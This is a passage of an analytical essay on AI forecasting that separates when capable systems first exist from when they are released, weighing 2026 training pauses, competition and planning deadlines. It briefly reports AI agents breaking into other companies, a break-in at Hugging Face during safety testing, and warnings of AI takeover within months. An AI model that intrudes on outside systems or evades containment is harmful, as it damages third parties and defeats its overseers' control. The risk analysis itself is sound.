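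Lifland and Bessent therefore disagree mainly about how China would respond to a pause. Pausing is very worthwhile if it makes an agreement possible, but a serious mistake if China ignores it. Developers' delays in 2026 didn't test how China would respond, because none lasted long enough for a government to base a negotiation on it.

There is a similar disagreement about whether a single company should stop. Häggström thought that a company on track to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, whatever its competitors do. Commenting on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley gave the case against this with illustrative odds. If things have about an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic leads and only 60 percent when someone else does, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

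RogerDearnaley's comparison assumes that other developers would carry on as before if Anthropic stopped. Häggström favors stopping partly to raise awareness, which could change what they do. The case for stopping alone therefore depends heavily on how likely others are to follow. Suppose a general slowdown would have a 95 percent chance of a good outcome. Stopping would then be the better choice if it had more than about a 57 percent chance of causing that slowdown.

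### How much room did competition leave?

These delays show that AI companies can slow down despite competition, at least briefly. OpenAI halted its most advanced training twice in three months. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks of pretraining though no incident had forced it to, and announced this in an essay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Investors did not obviously punish the company. Its shares were up about 8 percent early on the day the essay appeared, though many things affect a single day's price.

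The delays may also have hurt developers less than their length suggests. OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan, according to Siddiqui. Chips freed by a pause in training could have served paying customers. Siegler listed other possible motives for the August slowdown, including controlling costs before going public and keeping smaller competitors out. OpenAI's pauses also followed security failures, and a developer whose agents break into other companies has reasons to stop regardless of how close its rivals are.

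Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence that a lab could slow down, because OpenAI had resumed training by then. Still, Anthropic's waiting period suggests a limit to how far it could slow down alone. Amodei thought a wait of 60 to 90 days was promising for the whole industry, but his company adopted only 14 days by itself. The Straits Times attributed the difference to the pressure on labs to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors.

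In Gould and Bostock's simulation, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 89 days more than a 14-day wait does. If Anthropic would have chosen 60 days without rivals, and no other developer would have arrived first, competition brought superintelligence forward by about three months by keeping the wait short. This rough estimate could be too high, because Anthropic might have started with a short trial even without competitors. Amodei called the 14 days an experiment and said the company might lengthen it.

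A company's public calls for restraint are weaker evidence than a delay that puts it at a disadvantage. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at maximum speed for much longer. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had meanwhile worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company that felt unable to slow down because of competition should welcome rules that also bind its rivals, though it might reasonably object to the details of a particular bill.

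Looking only at announced delays also misses the times when a company considered slowing down and decided against it. Anthropic's decision in January could be more informative than its original delay. If a rival has pulled ahead by then and Anthropic still postpones pretraining because its security isn't ready, competition leaves more room for delay than the first six weeks showed. If Anthropic starts on schedule with the security work unfinished, competition would be a likely reason.

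## What does the difference change in a forecast?

Two forecasters can expect the same events and still name different years if one is predicting when a system will first exist and the other when customers will get it. The title of a forecast rarely makes clear which date it means, so readers usually have to check how the forecaster defines the event and what would count as proof that it has happened.

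### What published forecasts ask

The AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is about the capability date. It describes a "Superhuman AI Researcher" through a company's choice between having the world's best human researchers but no AI, and firing all its human researchers to rely on AI alone. The milestone arrives roughly when the company would prefer the AI, even if no customer can use the system. A second milestone, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

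All the forecasters think the first milestone will likely arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of the second arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given the first milestone only even odds of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which used data on unreleased models.

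The group's previous update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, relied partly on evidence that depends on release. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. One of their new methods used AI companies' revenue. A company that withheld its best model would earn less from it, so a forecast based on revenue could put the capability too late. Their preferred method used the speedup that AI gives the companies' own engineers, which doesn't have this problem.

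*When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a well-known question on the forecasting site Metaculus, is about when a system is announced, rather than when it first exists or is released. Its full title requires that developers have "tested, and publicly announced" the system. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to unmask it, assemble a detailed model car when given a robot body, and do very well on tests of knowledge and programming. Under the rules, which are copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the answer is the first date when a talk, press release, paper or other report publicly describes the system and its abilities.

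An announcement can come months before a release, as it did with OpenAI's o3. It can also come long after the capability date if a developer keeps quiet.

In August 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus was July 2032, and in March 2026 it was September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. The five-year gap between those dates and the AI Futures Project's 2027 is not an estimate of how long companies will keep the system secret, because the Metaculus question also requires robotics and its forecasters answered before METR's assessment appeared.

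Other questions are about release, including Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* (2025). A related market, Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, mixes events that require release with events that don't. One is the public release of a model with a certain exam score. Another is a credible organization's judgment that a system it has tested, "not necessarily released", could sustain itself without human help. To compare the odds of these two events, a trader has to guess how long developers will hold models back.

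The answers to some forecasting questions depend on what people say about AI. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence …* asked whether a government would announce by July 31, 2026, that its country had achieved AGI. A government could keep a real AGI system secret or claim AGI for a system that fell short.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of panelists would describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) criticized the institute for reporting the answers as probabilities, such as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. The panelists in 2030 will also have to judge from what they can see, so they may choose "moderate" when "rapid" would be correct if the most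 capable systems are secret.

### What AI researchers thought they were forecasting

Even explicit instructions may not get people to forecast the intended date. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023. In one question, they asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In another, they asked when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so both were about capability.

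The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks by 2047, but did not reach 50% for automating all occupations until 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so a gap of almost 70 years is hard to justify. Grace and her co-authors didn't know the cause. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the occupation question came after questions about specific jobs. Some respondents may also have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

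The format of the questions mattered too. Respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put the even-odds date for all tasks 17 years away, while those given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Because these effects are so large, the survey can't be used to estimate a release lag of a few months.

For 39 narrower tasks, the survey used a date that can come before the capability date. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. If a laboratory could have started in 2026 but waited until 2028, the task would have counted as feasible in 2026, at least two years before any system could do it.

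The survey is now mostly of historical interest. Its respondents gave AI even odds of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Three years later, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems.

Katja Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon", in reply to AlexChalk's (2025) question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a much earlier median of 2030 from a separate forecasting exercise. That exercise asked only about cognitive tasks, and its participants were not a sample of AI researchers. Their forecasts for 2025 were more accurate about what models could do than about what would happen once people had them. They were about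 right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

### How much should a report of shorter tests change?

Suppose a forecaster is considering two hypotheses. One is that racing speeds up both capability and release, and the other is that it speeds up release only. The forecaster thinks they are equally likely and then reads that a developer has cut its safety tests from weeks to days. The size of the update depends on how strongly each hypothesis predicted the report:

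odds of "both" afterward = odds before × (chance of the evidence if "both" ÷ chance of the evidence if "release only")

Each hypothesis predicts shorter tests. If the chance of a report of shorter tests is 90 percent under "both" and 85 percent under "release only", one report raises the odds of "both" from 1 to 1.06, and its probability from 50 to 51 percent. Ten independent reports would raise it to only 64 percent. Real reports would raise it less, because several often describe the same company or draw on the same sources.

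Other kinds of evidence can do much more. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each row starts again from even odds:

| Evidence | Chance if racing speeds up both | Chance if racing speeds up release only | Probability of "both" afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer shortens its safety tests | 90% | 85% | 51% |
| Internal models improve faster than they did a year earlier | 70% | 50% | 58% |
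| A developer raises its planned training compute just after a rival's launch | 70% | 35% | 67% |
| After surprise launches by rivals, internal models arrive earlier than planned | 60% | 15% | 80% |

The dates of a company's internal models can show that capability sped up, but AI's help with research could explain this without any effect from competition. The evidence is much stronger if the company's plans show what it expected before a rival surprised it. If internal models kept arriving on schedule after rivals' launches, the probability that competition brings forward both capability and release would fall from 50 to 32 percent.

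METR saw some of the right kinds of data at Anthropic, including training compute in each area and scores for internal models, according to a list that Mowshowitz quotes. But because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders have few of the records that could settle the question. They do have many reports about testing, but these barely affect the odds.

A report of shorter tests is still useful for forecasting a release under both hypotheses. Someone who had expected a three-month wait after training and now expects one month should move the release forecast two months earlier.

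The choice between the hypotheses matters to a capability forecast mainly if competition is going to change, because a forecaster who extends the recent trend has already included whatever competition contributed to it. Suppose a treaty would end the race, and that this would delay a capability by a year under "both" and not at all under "release only". If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the expected delay is six months. The report of shorter tests raises it to only about 6.2 months, while the evidence in the bottom row raises it to 9.6 months.

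### From a capability forecast to a release forecast

To convert a capability forecast into a release forecast, a forecaster has to add the expected release lag. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 but does not say when the public would get one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance such a system exists is 45 percent by the end of September 2027, 60 percent by the end of December 2027, 80 percent by the end of September 2028, and 85 percent by the end of December 2028.

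| Release lag | Chance of release by end of 2027 | Chance of release by end of 2028 | Date when release reaches even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 85% | October 2027 |
| 3 months | 45% | 80% | January 2028 |
| 12 months | 0% | 60% | October 2028 |
| Equal chances of 3 months and no release | 23% | 40% | Never |
| No release | 0% | 0% | Never |

The capability forecast is the same in every row. If a short wait and no release at all are equally likely, the chance of release never rises above 50 percent. The forecaster could then honestly answer "October 2027" when asked when the system will exist, and "never" when asked when its release becomes more likely than not.

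Questions about public systems could therefore resolve years late, or not at all, even if the capability forecast was right. A market on release would stay open as long as every developer kept its system internal. The Metaculus question could resolve without a release, but only if a developer described the system. Someone looking at these unresolved questions in 2029 might conclude that the forecasters of 2026 had been far too optimistic about AI progress.

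Adding the same lag to every possible capability date is only a rough method. If AI research speeds up greatly in 2027, companies may have more reason to keep models for their own use. The wait for release might then be longer after an early capability date than after a later one. For example, systems that first exist in June 2027 and March 2028 would both reach the public in June 2028 if the first waited a year and the second three months.

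Forecasters who start from public models have to convert in the other direction. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicted when the leading company would have an AI that could do all its coding much faster and more cheaply than its engineers. The forecast used trends from public models, so it subtracted an estimate of how long internal models would be ahead of them. The median estimate was 1.2 months, with an 80 percent chance that the gap would be between one week and six months.

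The gap at Anthropic in 2026 averaged about two months of progress, which is above the forecast's median but well within its range. This only partly tests the forecast, which estimated the gap at the moment the superhuman coder arrives.

Correcting for the lag between development and release also matters for current measurements. If a developer's internal models are two months ahead on the public trend that Kinniment and colleagues measured, they can complete tasks about 1.5 times as long as the best public models can. If they are four months ahead, the ratio is 2.2. Changes in the lag can also bend the trend line.

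Some forecasts use public evidence without a stated correction for the delay before release. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two. He thought this could happen first with a model well below the frontier. He based the forecast mainly on published papers and released products. Those products show what laboratories could do some months earlier, so forecasts like this may predict dates that are slightly too late.

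### Which date matters for planning?

The capability date sets the deadline for safety research that has to be ready before a developer starts using a system. Suppose a team starts work on a monitoring method in December 2026 and finishes in June 2028. The dangerous system first exists in September 2027 and is released to the public in September 2028. The developer's staff would have used the system for nine months without the method, but a planner who looked only at the release forecast would think the team had finished three months early.

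A longer release lag still gives the developer time for other safety work, such as studying the actual system, training it to refuse dangerous requests and warning the people who run vulnerable software. These measures can protect the public from misuse, but they come too late to prevent harm in the first months of internal use.

| Concern | Date that matters most |
|---|---|
| A model with bad goals does harm during tests or internal work | Capability date |
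| AI greatly speeds up the building of its successors | Capability date |
| Spies steal the model | Capability date |
| One company has sole use of a powerful system | Capability date for the start, release date for the end |
| Customers use the model for crime or attacks | Release date |
| Jobs, wages and economic growth change | Release date, followed by adoption |
| The public learns what AI can do | Announcement or release date, whichever comes first |

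Security work has an especially early deadline, because thieves can steal a model before its release. If a company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, Lifland and colleagues think China will probably be able to steal the instructions for training it, and perhaps the model itself. A theft could also bring misuse forward, since the thieves would have the model before customers did.

Economic planners need a later date than the one when powerful AI is first developed. In a March 2026 working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Tetlock and others surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public about the effects of AI. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in capability by 2030 but annual economic growth of only 2.5 percent. Official and private forecasters typically expected about 2 percent over the medium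 run. An employment agency that treated the date of development as the start of mass unemployment would probably act too early, although it could use the time before release to prepare.

A long lag between development and release may do the most damage to public warning. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in November that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. If he is right and the public gets models six months late, a dangerous model may do harm before voters and legislators have used one as capable. They would have to act on test results, leaks or the companies' own warnings.

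### Is release still the important barrier?

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thinks a smart model with bad goals would already do harm during training or internal tests. Axios reported that some evaluators therefore want outside testing during training, instead of just before a launch.

The Hugging Face break-in supports him, because it happened during safety testing. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late. Better isolation of models would help, but Lawrence Chan told Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

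Hobbhahn's argument is strongest for harm that a model causes through its own bad goals and applies much less to misuse. A model without such goals could still help a criminal who disguises a request. Most criminals can't make that request until the model is on sale, so the wait for release remains an important barrier unless someone steals the model first.

Release also exposes a model to far more situations. Suppose it fails dangerously once in every 10 million tasks. If staff give it a million tasks before launch, they have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing even one failure. If customers then give it a billion tasks a month, it will fail about 100 times a month. The difference is smaller at a company that runs huge numbers of AI agents internally, but those agents mostly do the company's own kind of work.

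Much of the risk after release depends on organizations that didn't build the model. Miriam Vogel, who heads EqualAI, told Axios that most people encounter AI through companies such as banks, social media platforms and news organizations. A developer's internal tests can't show how well each of these companies will supervise the model.

Launch dates are also much easier to check than capability dates, which outsiders can usually establish only with a developer's help. A launch proves that the capability existed by that day. Without launches, it is hard to tell whether progress has stalled or developers are holding models back. Holding back is much more likely if a company keeps increasing its training compute and publishing results from models that nobody can buy.
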